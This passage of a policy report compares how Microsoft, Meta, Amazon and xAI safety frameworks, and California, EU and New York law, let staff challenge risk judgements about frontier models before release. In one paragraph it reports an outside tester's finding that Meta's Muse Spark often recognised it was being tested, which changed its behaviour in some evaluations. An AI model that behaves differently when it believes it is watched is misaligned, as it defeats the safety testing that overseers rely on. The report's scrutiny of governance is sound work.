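The evaluation file may be a better place for the objection. Microsoft requires each capability evaluation to include a statement on how robust the method was, what it assumed, and "any concerns about the effectiveness or validity of the evaluation". An evaluator who believes the testers gave up too early could say so there, and anyone who later opened the file would see it. The requirement covers doubts about the test, not about the conclusion Microsoft drew from it. Microsoft also doesn't say who writes the statement, or whether the lead author must include a colleague's minority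 view. Even so, the statement is the closest thing to a written record of dissent in either company's framework.

### How Meta sets the risk level and approves release

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2, identifies its decision-makers more clearly than Google's or Microsoft's framework does. The Chief AI Officer oversees the whole evaluation and mitigation process. The Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under the Chief AI Officer, carries out the assessments. Together they assign each model a risk threshold, usually based on tests of a version without safeguards.

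Meta uses three risk levels. A model is "moderate or lower" if it couldn't substantially contribute to any threat scenario Meta has defined, and "high" if deploying it could substantially contribute to one. A model is "critical" if it is dangerous even to keep developing, or if it would uniquely enable an attack in a way that safeguards can't prevent. Meta may release a high-risk model only after safeguards reduce its risk to "moderate or lower".

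The research or product teams then review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines "as needed". Meta describes the next step in two ways. In one passage, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director decides whether to approve the model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. In another, deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. The passages are consistent if the Director can send a model back but only the Chief AI Officer can release it. Who makes the decision matters to a dissenter, because an objection to the Director's decision could go up to the Chief AI Officer, but Meta doesn't provide for anyone to hear an objection to the Chief AI Officer's own decision.

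In version 1.1 of the framework, Meta (2025) left release decisions to "a leadership team" and had unnamed senior decision-makers approve the final assessment of how much a model would help an attacker. The main text had no rule on staff reports. Version 2 is better because employees now know who decides and can expect some kind of channel for their concerns. But Meta also replaced a group with two people, one of whom supervises the other, so an employee with doubts has fewer independent people to persuade. When Meta introduced version 2 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), it said the update strengthened its deployment decisions but didn't mention reports from staff.

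### The protocol Meta is still developing

Meta already has a whistleblower and complaint policy. An older edition of its code of conduct, *Keep Building Better*, lists general ways for employees to raise concerns, including through their own manager or another manager, the legal and compliance teams, internal audit, and an anonymous line called SpeakUp.

Meta writes that it "is developing further protocols" for reporting noncompliance with its framework and any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The phrase "specific and substantial danger" also appears in California's SB 53. Employees will be able to report confidentially or anonymously, and Meta plans to update them regularly on the report's status and any steps taken. It promises to protect employees who report noncompliance in good faith or refuse to do something unlawful.

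Neither kind of report covers an honest disagreement about a threshold. An evaluator who thought the testers had stopped too early could try filing a noncompliance report, because Meta commits to assigning thresholds "with maximum elicitation in mind", meaning that testers should try to draw out the most a model can do. This might work, but it would mean accusing the two officials of breaking their own framework. It also wouldn't help an evaluator who accepted the scores and disputed only whether the model's help was "substantial".

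Meta doesn't appear to have announced that the protocol is finished. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July about an update to the model behind its Meta AI assistant, still directed readers to version 2 of the framework, in which the protocol is still only a plan. Meta may have completed the protocol internally, and California law requires large developers to have a reporting channel in any case.

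### Reports that reach the decision-makers

Under the planned protocol, Meta will "ultimately" submit all reports to its internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. If an employee reported that the two officials had approved a model without a test that the framework requires, both of them would receive the report.

Anonymity would help less than it seems to, because only a few people at any company run biological tests on an unreleased model, and readers could often tell which of them wrote a report detailed enough to be useful. The Director is responsible for the risk assessments these testers carry out, and the Chief AI Officer is responsible for making sure the Director has enough staff and money. A rule against retaliation would cover a dismissal, but it is much harder to prove that someone got duller projects the following year because they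 filed a report.

Meta has good reasons to inform the two officials. They can stop a release faster than almost anyone, and they may not know that a team skipped a test. Keeping the report from them would often be worse for safety. The conflict of interest arises because Meta doesn't also send the report to someone with authority over them, such as the chief executive or a committee of the board.

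The governance function reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. Its staff don't set the threshold, so the officials who do couldn't ignore a report without someone else knowing. Meta describes the team as periodically reviewing its risk management and overseeing product teams' compliance, with enough access and resources to do so. But Meta doesn't say whom the team reports to, or whether it can delay a release, overrule the Chief AI Officer or take a report to the board. The team could check whether staff ran a required test, but it has no stated role in deciding whether the result amounts to "high". Meta's board oversees product and regulatory compliance, so a determined governance team might get a serious report to the directors, but an employee can't rely on that.

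Microsoft gives staff concerns a clearer path to the board. According to its compliance page, a Compliance and Ethics team works under the company's vice chair and president, who is also its chief compliance officer and reports to both the chief executive and the board's Audit Committee. A deputy general counsel also has direct access to that committee. But Microsoft doesn't name the Executive Officers who approve AI deployments. If the president is one of them, the head of the compliance program also approves deployments, and the deputy general counsel's direct access to the committee becomes the main protection against a conflict of interest.

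### What Meta publishes about its decisions

Meta promises to publish a preparedness report for each closed or open release of a frontier model. The report must give the reasons for the deployment decision and describe the internal governance processes that led to the recommendation. It would be the natural place for Meta to tell the public about any staff objections.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, was the first. Its governance section names the Chief AI Officer and the Director as the key decision-makers and says they coordinated with the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. Meta writes that the review "resulted in alignment on deployment scope", meaning agreement, and in sign-off on the risk thresholds. This wording doesn't show whether anyone disagreed during the review.

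In June, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) repeated this account more briefly for a version of the model that reasons for longer. The July report on Muse Spark 1.1 has one paragraph on governance, which mentions neither official. That release arguably called for more explanation, since Meta was opening the model to outside developers and could no longer rule out a "high" rating for cyberattacks before safeguards were applied. Perhaps nobody objected, but none of the three governance sections states whether anyone did.

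A careful employee could have questioned two of Meta's judgements about Muse Spark. In the first report, Meta put off a full assessment of whether the model could help well-resourced groups develop new biological weapons until a future deployment triggered one, although it believed the model might pose similar risks there. The outside tester Apollo Research also found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had ever observed, meaning that the model often recognised it was in a test. Meta investigated and found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision. Both judgements may well be right, but the reports are long and candid about many of the model's weaknesses, and they could reasonably have included a sentence about internal disagreement.

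Meta commits to disclosing known problems that could prevent its safety tests from predicting real-world risk. An evaluator who doubted the tests could ask colleagues to include that doubt in the disclosure. The public would then learn about the technical point but not that a member of staff had objected to the decision.

### The scores

| Question | Microsoft, February 2026 | Meta, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
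| May staff object to the judgement? | Partly: "concerns" about the framework's implementation | Silent: only noncompliance and serious danger |
| Does the company record the objection? | Partly: a statement of concerns about the evaluation's validity | Silent: a planned route for other kinds of report |
| Does it reach someone other than the decision-maker? | Partly: a compliance channel with access to the board | Silent: the governance function, for other kinds of report |
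| Must someone answer it before release? | Silent: a promise to follow up, with no deadline | Silent: planned updates on a report's status |
| Does the company disclose it? | Silent: publishes evaluations and the risk rating | Silent: publishes the governance process and known test problems |

Microsoft's third score depends partly on its compliance page, because the framework refers employees to existing channels but does not specify who runs them. The 2025 edition would have earned the same five scores, since it already included the statement on each evaluation's validity.

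Meta's third score is the most debatable. The governance function isn't the decision-maker, so a generous auditor could give Meta a "partly" for including it. But it would receive reports of noncompliance and danger, not objections to a judgement. If the finished protocol also accepts disagreements, Meta would move up on both the first and third questions. Version 1.1 would have scored "silent" on every question.

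### The test case at Microsoft

Microsoft still rates a model "high" if it gives meaningful help to someone of medium skill, and "medium" if it gives "some assistance" to an expert with PhD-level training. The official score is medium, but the evaluator thinks it should be high.

The evaluator's best chance is to put doubts about the testing into the evaluation file before the score is final. The evaluator could also ask for an outside opinion. At Microsoft, internal experts who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to involve outside testers, so the evaluator could make the case to them without accusing anyone.

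Once the score is settled, the evaluator can file a report through the Integrity Portal and cite the framework's invitation to raise concerns about its implementation. The category that seems closest, Trusted Technology Review, is for reporting policy violations, and the evaluator has none to report. Microsoft hasn't promised a reply by the release date, and the release can go ahead without one.

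A mistaken score could also last longer under the 2026 edition. In the 2025 edition, Microsoft committed to repeating the deeper assessment at least every six months, but now it does so only if the deployed model's risk profile changes materially. Microsoft still runs the lighter benchmark screening every six months, but that screening measures general abilities, so it probably wouldn't reveal that the original biology score was too low.

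### The test case at Meta

Meta has kept its biological threat scenario about small groups with modest skills. The evaluator thinks the model could substantially contribute to that scenario, but the Chief AI Officer and the Director have rated the model "moderate or lower".

Meta's recent practice would have helped the evaluator before that point. Meta rated Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk "high" because its tests couldn't rule out the danger. Under that standard, the evaluator would have had a strong argument by showing that the tests left the question open, without needing to prove that the model had crossed the threshold. But the argument would have rested on how Meta handled an earlier model, not on an explicit rule in the framework.

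After the decision, the evaluator is in a weaker position than at Microsoft. Even if Meta had finished the protocol, it would have no category for the objection. The evaluator could go to another manager, internal audit or the SpeakUp line, but Meta doesn't connect these general routes to the release of a model. Most people would probably first go back to the two officials, which might work if they are open-minded.

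If the release goes ahead, later versions with changes that Meta considers non-material inherit the same threshold, and the mistake with it. The preparedness report must describe how the testers drew out the model's abilities and how much time and resources they spent. An outside biologist who read it might notice that the effort was too small, and could raise the same objection as the evaluator without knowing that anyone inside Meta had made it.

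## Amazon and xAI: frameworks that escalate test results and incidents

Amazon's and xAI's frameworks both mention employee escalation, but not as a way to disagree with a judgement. Amazon's evaluators must report test results above a danger threshold to senior officials, and its general advice to escalate doubts is about information security. xAI lists "employee escalation" as one way of noticing incidents. The same version of its framework drops an earlier promise that staff could anonymously report breaches of the framework.

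### Which Amazon text is in force

Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025, at the time of the Paris AI summit. It committed to reviewing the text at least once a year, so the first review was due by February 2026, but no revised version seems to have followed. Amazon may still have kept this commitment, since it said it would update the text "as necessary", which allows for a review that changes nothing, and it didn't commit to announcing its reviews.

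Amazon was still using the 2025 version of its framework at least until January 2026. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (October 2025), written for the same international scheme as Microsoft's, cites sections of the framework by their titles in the February version. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the model in the framework's three areas of risk.

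Amazon has reorganized its AI work since publishing its framework in February 2025. The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon stopped developing most of its Nova models, closed its AGI Lab and moved resources to a group called Frontier Model Research. The framework still lists an "AGI SF Lab", apparently the same one, among Amazon's investments in safety. On 1 December 2026 the new group released Ergo, which Amazon (2026) describes as a frontier model with open weights that anyone can download and run. A new model family could well prompt a new framework, so an auditor should score the February 2025 text but check again for a successor.

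### The route for results above a threshold

Amazon sets one Critical Capability Threshold each for CBRN weapons, offensive hacking, and automated AI research. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it can give expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon. The instruction must also go materially beyond what public research and existing tools offer.

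Amazon's testers begin with a maximal capability evaluation to find the most a model can do. If an evaluation result exceeds the threshold, the team that ran the evaluation must report it to the senior vice president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders review the plan for safeguards, ask how Amazon will measure whether they work, and approve the safeguards before deployment. They also review a test of the finished safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision".

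This route is clearer than Google's because an employee can tell from the job titles who will read the report. Two of the three recipients don't build models, but the SVP has a stake in the release. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that Peter DeSantis, the senior vice president over foundational AI, introduced Ergo to customers. He probably holds the role the framework means, in which case the executive who presents a model on stage also receives the warnings about it. Amazon doesn't explain how the three recipients share the decision, or what happens if the Chief Security Officer wants to stop a release and the SVP doesn't.

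### What the route leaves out

The duty to report applies only to results above the threshold. Amazon promises that other results will be "reviewed during launch processes", but doesn't say by whom. If an evaluator thinks an official finding of "below" is wrong, the duty to report still doesn't apply, so the disputed result need not reach senior officials.

When the team finds that a model has crossed the threshold, three senior people review the evidence and can correct a mistaken finding, perhaps after some delay. Nobody senior has to review a finding that a model is below the threshold, although a mistake there is the dangerous kind and the kind an objector would be trying to prevent.

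Amazon requires a report on "any evaluation" that exceeds the threshold, and elsewhere it says that a single evaluation usually isn't enough to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. On a more generous but reasonable reading, one alarming study might therefore have to go to the three officials even if the team's overall conclusion was reassuring. This reading doesn't help a dissenting evaluator much, because the threshold isn't a score, and the team the evaluator disagrees with judges whether a study shows that a non-expert could reliably build a weapon.

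The results for Nova 2.0 Lite show how this could happen. Krishna and colleagues at Amazon report that an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, ran a study with nearly 800 participants to see how much the model helped people plan attacks. The firm concluded that the model was below the overall CBRN threshold but found a "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of the plans. Amazon then strengthened its filters and its monitoring of related topics.

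An evaluator could have objected to "overall". Nothing in the threshold requires a model to help with all four kinds of weapon, and Krishna and colleagues say separately that the model was below the threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, without saying so for radiological ones. The defence would be that a better plan is still a long way from a working device, and I think that defence is probably right. But since the official answer was "below", the framework didn't oblige anyone to put the question to the Chief Security Officer. (Perhaps someone did anyway.)

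Amazon deserves credit for adding safeguards that the framework didn't require and for publishing the result, so outsiders can dispute it. But those safeguards were filters and monitoring, which Amazon can change because it runs the model on its own servers. It couldn't do the same for copies of Ergo that people run themselves. Business Today's *Amazon unveils Ergo, its first open weight AI model* reports that Amazon assessed Ergo for harmful content, agent behaviour and privacy, and that anyone who hosts the model is responsible for securing it. That list doesn't show whether Amazon also tested Ergo against its three thresholds. If it did, and wrongly judged Ergo to be below them, the mistake would be much harder to repair than it was for Nova.

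### "When in doubt, escalate"

The phrase most likely to mislead a reader is "when in doubt, escalate", which appears in an appendix on Amazon's security practices. Amazon writes that training and principles such as this one, "see something, say something" and "no blame" reinforce its security culture. Taken alone, the phrase is close to what an evaluator needs, because it encourages people to raise a doubt without having to allege that anyone broke a rule.

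Amazon's escalation principle appears in an appendix about protecting its systems and data, and the surrounding passages cover background checks, computer access and data centre security. Under it, an engineer who notices a strange login should escalate it. Amazon doesn't extend the principle to capability test results or say who must receive or answer an escalated doubt. It also describes the principle as part of its culture, whereas it says the team "will" report results above a threshold.

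An evaluator could still make good use of the slogan. The same appendix requires every AI project to pass a "full security and safety review" by a central security team, which gives an evaluator a reason to approach that team, and the Chief Security Officer already receives threshold reports. A manager would also find it awkward to criticise an employee for following a company slogan. That protection is useful, but it isn't a commitment, so it doesn't qualify as "partly".

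Amazon's framework doesn't refer employees to the company's code of conduct or ethics line, so neither can improve the framework's score. An auditor should score them separately, as with Google's code. Amazon's 2025 transparency report doesn't describe a way for staff to object. In response to a question about mechanisms for reporting vulnerabilities and incidents, Amazon listed automated threat detection, teams that deal with abuse of its cloud services, and programmes for outside security researchers. The report also describes a central Responsible AI Governance team that coordinates policy and compliance across the company. This team would be a sensible place to send an objection, but the report doesn't mention staff doing so.

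### What xAI removed

xAI has changed its rules on staff concerns more than any of the other four, mostly by deleting them. xAI (2025) issued the earliest of the three versions, then called the *Risk Management Framework*, on 20 August 2025. It renamed the document the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* in the version of 30 December, which it said complied with California's new law. xAI (2026) rewrote the text with an effective date of 30 June, borrowing much of its vocabulary from an EU code of practice.

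| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports that xAI broke the framework | "Will allow", with protection from retaliation | "Allow", with the same protection | Not mentioned |
| Whistleblowing to government | Employees "have whistleblower protections" | Same | Not mentioned |
| Employee escalation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A way of identifying incidents |
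| Survey of employees' views on AI progress | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Numerical limits for release | Two | Two | None |
| Named decision-maker | None | None | None |

xAI's 2025 versions wouldn't have helped an evaluator with an honest disagreement. The anonymous channel was for "nonadherence", and the whistleblower sentence covered concerns raised with government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". xAI also listed the anonymous channel among information it "may publish", so it is a little uncertain how firm the promise was. Still, employees who saw a colleague skip a required step could cite a sentence that protected them, and the June text has no such sentence.

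xAI's numerical limits made its provision for anonymous reporting more useful. One allowed xAI to release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The other required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test of whether models lie under pressure. Both measured a model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, so they wouldn't have settled a dispute about whether the model could help build a weapon. But if a team had released a model that answered 1 in 10 restricted questions, any employee could have recognised the breach and reported it anonymously.

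In June xAI replaced these numbers with "acceptance criteria" and "risk tiers" that it doesn't set out. It now says the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", which is probably a more realistic description of how anyone makes such decisions. The new text also adds harmful manipulation as a risk. But xAI relies more on judgement than before and gives employees less to cite when they think the judgement is wrong.

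xAI also dropped a less important plan to survey employees on their "views and projections" about future AI capabilities and possibly publish the results. The survey wasn't a channel for objections, but no other passage in any version of xAI's framework mentioned possibly telling the public what staff thought about capabilities.

The deletions may have an innocent explanation. xAI reorganised the whole document, and its lawyers may have seen no need to repeat protections that employees already have by law. An internal channel could also exist without being mentioned in the framework. The June text doesn't list its changes or say that it replaces the December one. It most likely does, since both have the same title, but xAI may regard the older text as its California framework and the newer one as its European one. In that case the anonymous channel would still be in force.

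### Incidents and risk owners

The June version lists "employee escalation" among the ways to identify "critical incidents or imminent threats", along with testing, automatic monitoring, public comments on the social network X, and feedback from users and other outsiders. xAI says it will investigate the causes and effects of any incident it identifies, and that it may shut the system down temporarily. An employee who finds evidence that people are already using Grok to plan an attack can therefore expect a response.

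As at Microsoft, an evaluator with doubts about an unreleased model has no incident to report and would probably have to exaggerate to call its release an imminent threat.

Escalations would go to "risk owners", whom xAI makes responsible for mitigating identified risks and monitoring for incidents. When xAI introduced the role in August 2025, its only duty was mitigation. The December version added incident monitoring and periodic audits of whether staff were following the framework. In June xAI removed the audits from risk owners' duties, and it now promises "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" in the governance section instead. This may be an improvement, because a risk owner who audits the handling of their own risk isn't very independent. xAI doesn't say how senior risk owners are, whether they can stop a release, or how an employee finds out who they are.

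The governance section of xAI's framework is two sentences long. xAI says it maintains governance structures designed to meet legal requirements and implement the framework, and that its practices include the legal and compliance reviews and managing risks throughout a model's life. It doesn't name anyone who makes the capability determination or the deployment decision. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the updated frameworks of five companies, including xAI, sometimes lack "clear decision authority".

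xAI's place in a larger company makes this harder to work out. It is now part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, but the June text is in the name of xAI LLC and doesn't mention SpaceX. A reader can't tell whether SpaceX's executives or board have any say over the release of a model, or whether xAI employees can use SpaceX's internal reporting channels. Either would matter to an objector, because a parent company is an obvious place to take a dispute that the subsidiary's own managers have already decided. (A lawsuit by a former xAI engineer, discussed with the other recorded cases, is a reminder that some disputes leave the company altogether.)

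### The scores

Both frameworks are silent on all five questions.

| Question | Amazon, February 2025 | xAI, 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May staff object to the judgement? | Silent: "when in doubt, escalate", about security | Silent: "employee escalation", about incidents |
| Does the company record the objection? | Silent: no record beyond the evaluation results | Silent: documents the results of its risk assessments |
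| Does it reach someone other than the decision-maker? | Silent: three named roles, for results above a threshold | Silent: unnamed risk owners, for incidents |
| Must someone answer it before release? | Silent: a go/no-go decision on safeguards | Silent: a finding that the risks are acceptable |
| Does the company disclose it? | Silent: publishes information about its evaluations | Silent: reports incidents to authorities where the law requires |

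Amazon's third score was the hardest to decide. The recipients named in its framework would be good people to hear an objection, and one added sentence could give evaluators access to them. Under the current wording, they receive the team's findings but not a member's dissent from those findings.

The two earlier xAI versions would also have scored "silent" throughout, so the scores do not show the real loss for xAI's employees between December and June.

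### The test case at Amazon

The evaluator believes the model has crossed the weapons threshold because of its help with biology, and the rest of the team disagrees. The argument might well start with a result like that of Nova 2.0 Lite, which scored 29% on a test of practical virology problems. Expert virologists average about 22% on the test, even with internet access. The evaluator could say that a model that beats experts at fixing laboratory problems must greatly help an amateur. Colleagues could reply that answering questions differs from doing laboratory work, and that the threshold requires a non-expert to succeed reliably.

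If the colleagues prevail, the team doesn't have to report anything. The evaluator's best option under the framework is to insist that at least one evaluation exceeded the threshold, so the team must report it. If the team lead refuses, the evaluator can write to the Chief Security Officer and cite the advice to escalate when in doubt. But Amazon hasn't promised a reply, and the launch can continue in the meantime.

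Senior leaders might still have some role. Amazon tests the safeguards of every frontier model, and its sentence about the go/no-go decision could mean that leaders review those tests for all models, not only those past a threshold. Even if so, they would learn how well the safeguards worked, but not that a tester thought the model needed stronger ones.

An outside firm could also reach the evaluator's conclusion independently, as Nemesys partly did on radiological weapons. Amazon promises to retest a released model only before a major update that could meaningfully improve its abilities.

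### The test case at xAI

The evaluator at xAI would have trouble stating the disagreement in the framework's terms, because the June text has no published biological threshold. They would have to argue that the model belongs in a higher internal risk tier, or that the company hasn't left the "margin of security" it promises.

xAI does give the evaluator one good argument. It says the final decision takes account of "how robust and reliable the evaluation methods were", so a complaint that the testers gave up too early is relevant to the decision by the company's own account. The evaluator could take this to the risk owner for biological weapons, if they know who that is. xAI also says it may limit a model's full functions to trusted users, so the evaluator could propose restricting the biology features rather than delaying the launch, which managers might find easier to accept.

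xAI doesn't describe any further step if the risk owner isn't persuaded. In December, the evaluator could have relied on a written promise against retaliation when reporting a breach, though it didn't cover disagreements. Now they would have to trust their manager or a policy that the framework doesn't mention.

After release, xAI may run another evaluation if it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has materially changed, and it will carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year. The evaluator could raise the matter again at either point. But a doubt that existed before launch isn't a change, so without new evidence the evaluator might have to wait for the yearly assessment.

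## What California, New York, Illinois and EU rules require on staff concerns

When xAI dropped its promise of anonymous reporting in June 2026, its California employees probably kept a similar right under state law. California requires the largest AI developers to run an anonymous channel for reports of serious danger and of violations of its AI act. The European Union's code of practice lists the freedom to challenge risk decisions as a sign of a healthy company. But these rules and the new laws in New York and Illinois don't appear to require a company to answer an employee who thinks colleagues followed the rules but reached the wrong conclusion.

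### Who and what SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and a separate chapter on whistleblowers. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and run an anonymous channel for staff concerns.

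Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon easily pass the revenue test, so their status depends on whether they have trained a large enough model. In late January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, counted only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. xAI's status has probably changed since then, because SpaceX's revenue now counts towards the threshold. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff also from January 2026, includes Google among the developers that California and EU law govern.

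The act gives its broadest protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include harm from catastrophic risks, such as expert-level help with biological weapons, so the biological evaluator in the test case should qualify. It is less clear whether an engineer who builds the testing software would, and the Institute for Law & AI expects that a court may have to decide. Contractors don't qualify because legislators removed them from the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

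A covered employee may disclose information if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate, discover or correct the problem, so an email to a manager can be protected. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the act doesn't explicitly protect disclosures to the public, even in an emergency.

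California's general whistleblower law protects other employees when they report a violation of the law, including this act, but not when they report a danger that breaks no law.

A covered employee who sues over retaliation must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. This should help an evaluator whose manager claims that a demotion was about performance.

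### The anonymous channel

Large developers must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report a danger or a violation anonymously. They must send the person who reported it a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must also share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors.

If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, but the act doesn't forbid sharing it. Meta's plan to send every report to the two officials who set risk levels could therefore be lawful even when a report is about them. An employee might argue that such a process isn't "reasonable", a word the act doesn't define. The Institute for Law & AI warns that people may avoid a channel run by an executive who could be the subject of a report.

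The same analysis notes that an employee needs only a good-faith belief to submit a report, but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim under the act. If an evaluator's name leaked and a court found the belief honest but unreasonable, the evaluator would have no claim despite having used the channel properly. The act also doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to find out who sent an anonymous report.

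### Whether a dispute over a threshold qualifies

An honest dispute over a threshold isn't in itself a protected disclosure, but it becomes one if the evaluator has reasonable cause to believe that the model poses the danger the act describes. That danger is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. For a biological threat, the model would have to provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon.

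How close a dispute comes to meeting the act's requirements depends on the company's threshold. Amazon's threshold refers to expert-level instruction, so an evaluator who thinks a model has crossed it believes most of what the act requires. Microsoft's "high" rating requires only meaningful help to someone of medium skill, which may fall short of expert-level help. A dispute over one of Google's lower Tracked levels, which are meant for harm that isn't severe, would rarely qualify.

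Reasonable cause also depends on how confident the evaluator is. In the test case, the evaluator has concluded that the model crossed the threshold and can point to results, which is a good start toward showing reasonable cause. The act refers to a risk, so the evaluator doesn't have to claim that anyone is planning an attack. A colleague who thinks only that the tests can't rule out the ability has a much weaker case, because not knowing whether a danger exists is different from having cause to believe it does. That doubt can still count inside a company, as it did in Meta's rating of Muse Spark.

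The act also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form elsewhere. Evaluators often disagree about whether information meets this test, since the value of a model's help depends on what a person could have found without it. A company's lawyers could use that disagreement as a defence.

The evaluator could instead allege that the company violated the act. A large developer violates the act if it breaks its own framework, but a mistaken judgement reached by the required steps doesn't break the framework. The act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk seems more promising, because the company must publish a summary of the assessment the evaluator thinks is wrong, but the ban doesn't apply to reasonable statements made in good faith. The company's summary will usually qualify for that exemption if both sides are honest and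 have evidence.

Legal commentators disagree about how easily whistleblowers can qualify for the act's protection. The Institute for Law & AI says the "reasonable cause" standard favours whistleblowers, but worries that the high bar for catastrophic risk will discourage them. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that the definitions are so restrictive that courts will dismiss many valid cases. She prefers a federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a possible violation or security vulnerability in good faith, without requiring a minimum number of deaths.

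If the evaluator's report does qualify, the company must investigate it and send monthly updates, but it can release the model before the first update is due.

### The EU code's measure on risk culture

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice drafted by independent experts describes one way to meet those duties. Measure 8.3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter (European Commission, July 2025) commits signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for managing risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way.

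The measure gives seven examples of indicators of a healthy culture. Four of them bear directly on an employee with a concern:

- "allowing clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk"
- anonymous surveys that find staff "comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", aware of the channels for doing so, and familiar with the company's framework
- internal reporting channels that staff actively use, with reports "acted upon appropriately"
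- no retaliation against anyone who gives the authorities information from their work about these risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is true

"Challenge of decisions" describes what the evaluator wants to do and doesn't require an allegation of danger or misconduct. But it is only an example of an indicator, in a list that ends with "and/or", so a signatory could promote a healthy culture in other ways. Kodama and Chen overstate the duty when they tell laboratory staff that signatories "are required to" allow open challenge of risk decisions. A company without such a process wouldn't automatically break the code, though it might have trouble showing that its culture was healthy.

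The indicator on retaliation is more detailed, covering dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile workplace. However, it deals with retaliation against people who go to the authorities and doesn't mention those who object inside the company.

Other parts of the chapter could help an objector indirectly. One way to satisfy Measure 8.1 involves giving the job of monitoring risk to an executive who isn't responsible for research or products, and that executive would be a good person to hear an objection. (Google's phrase about responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" closely follows this measure.) Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment and, on request, show them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. It doesn't require them to record anyone's dissent from those decisions.

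An evaluator who thinks the testers gave up too early could also cite the code's standards for evaluation teams. Kodama and Chen list these as adequate staff, computing power and model access, with at least twenty business days recommended. After release, a signatory must update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. New evidence from the evaluator could provide those grounds, but repeating an old disagreement probably wouldn't.

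### Which companies signed

Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, according to the signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It declined the chapters on transparency and copyright, so it has the same duties on risk culture as the other signatories.

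Meta refused to sign the European Commission's AI code. It objected that the code would hold back innovation and criticised Europe's whole approach to AI, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*.

Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show by other adequate means that it does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) explains that a company in this position has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet its legal obligations, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. A thorough gap analysis would show how Meta lets staff challenge a decision, but Meta doesn't have to use that method, and the public might never see the result.

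Employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had further protection since August 2026, when the EU's whistleblowing directive began to apply to reports about the AI Act. An evaluator in California or London wouldn't normally have such a contract. According to Kodama and Chen, the AI Office also has an online tool for whistleblowers.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adds no protection for staff who raise concerns. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Whistleblower Network News reported that an earlier bill would have banned large developers from retaliating against employees who disclosed information about AI risks, with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation.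 Legislators removed those protections by amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. No section heading in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mentions employees.

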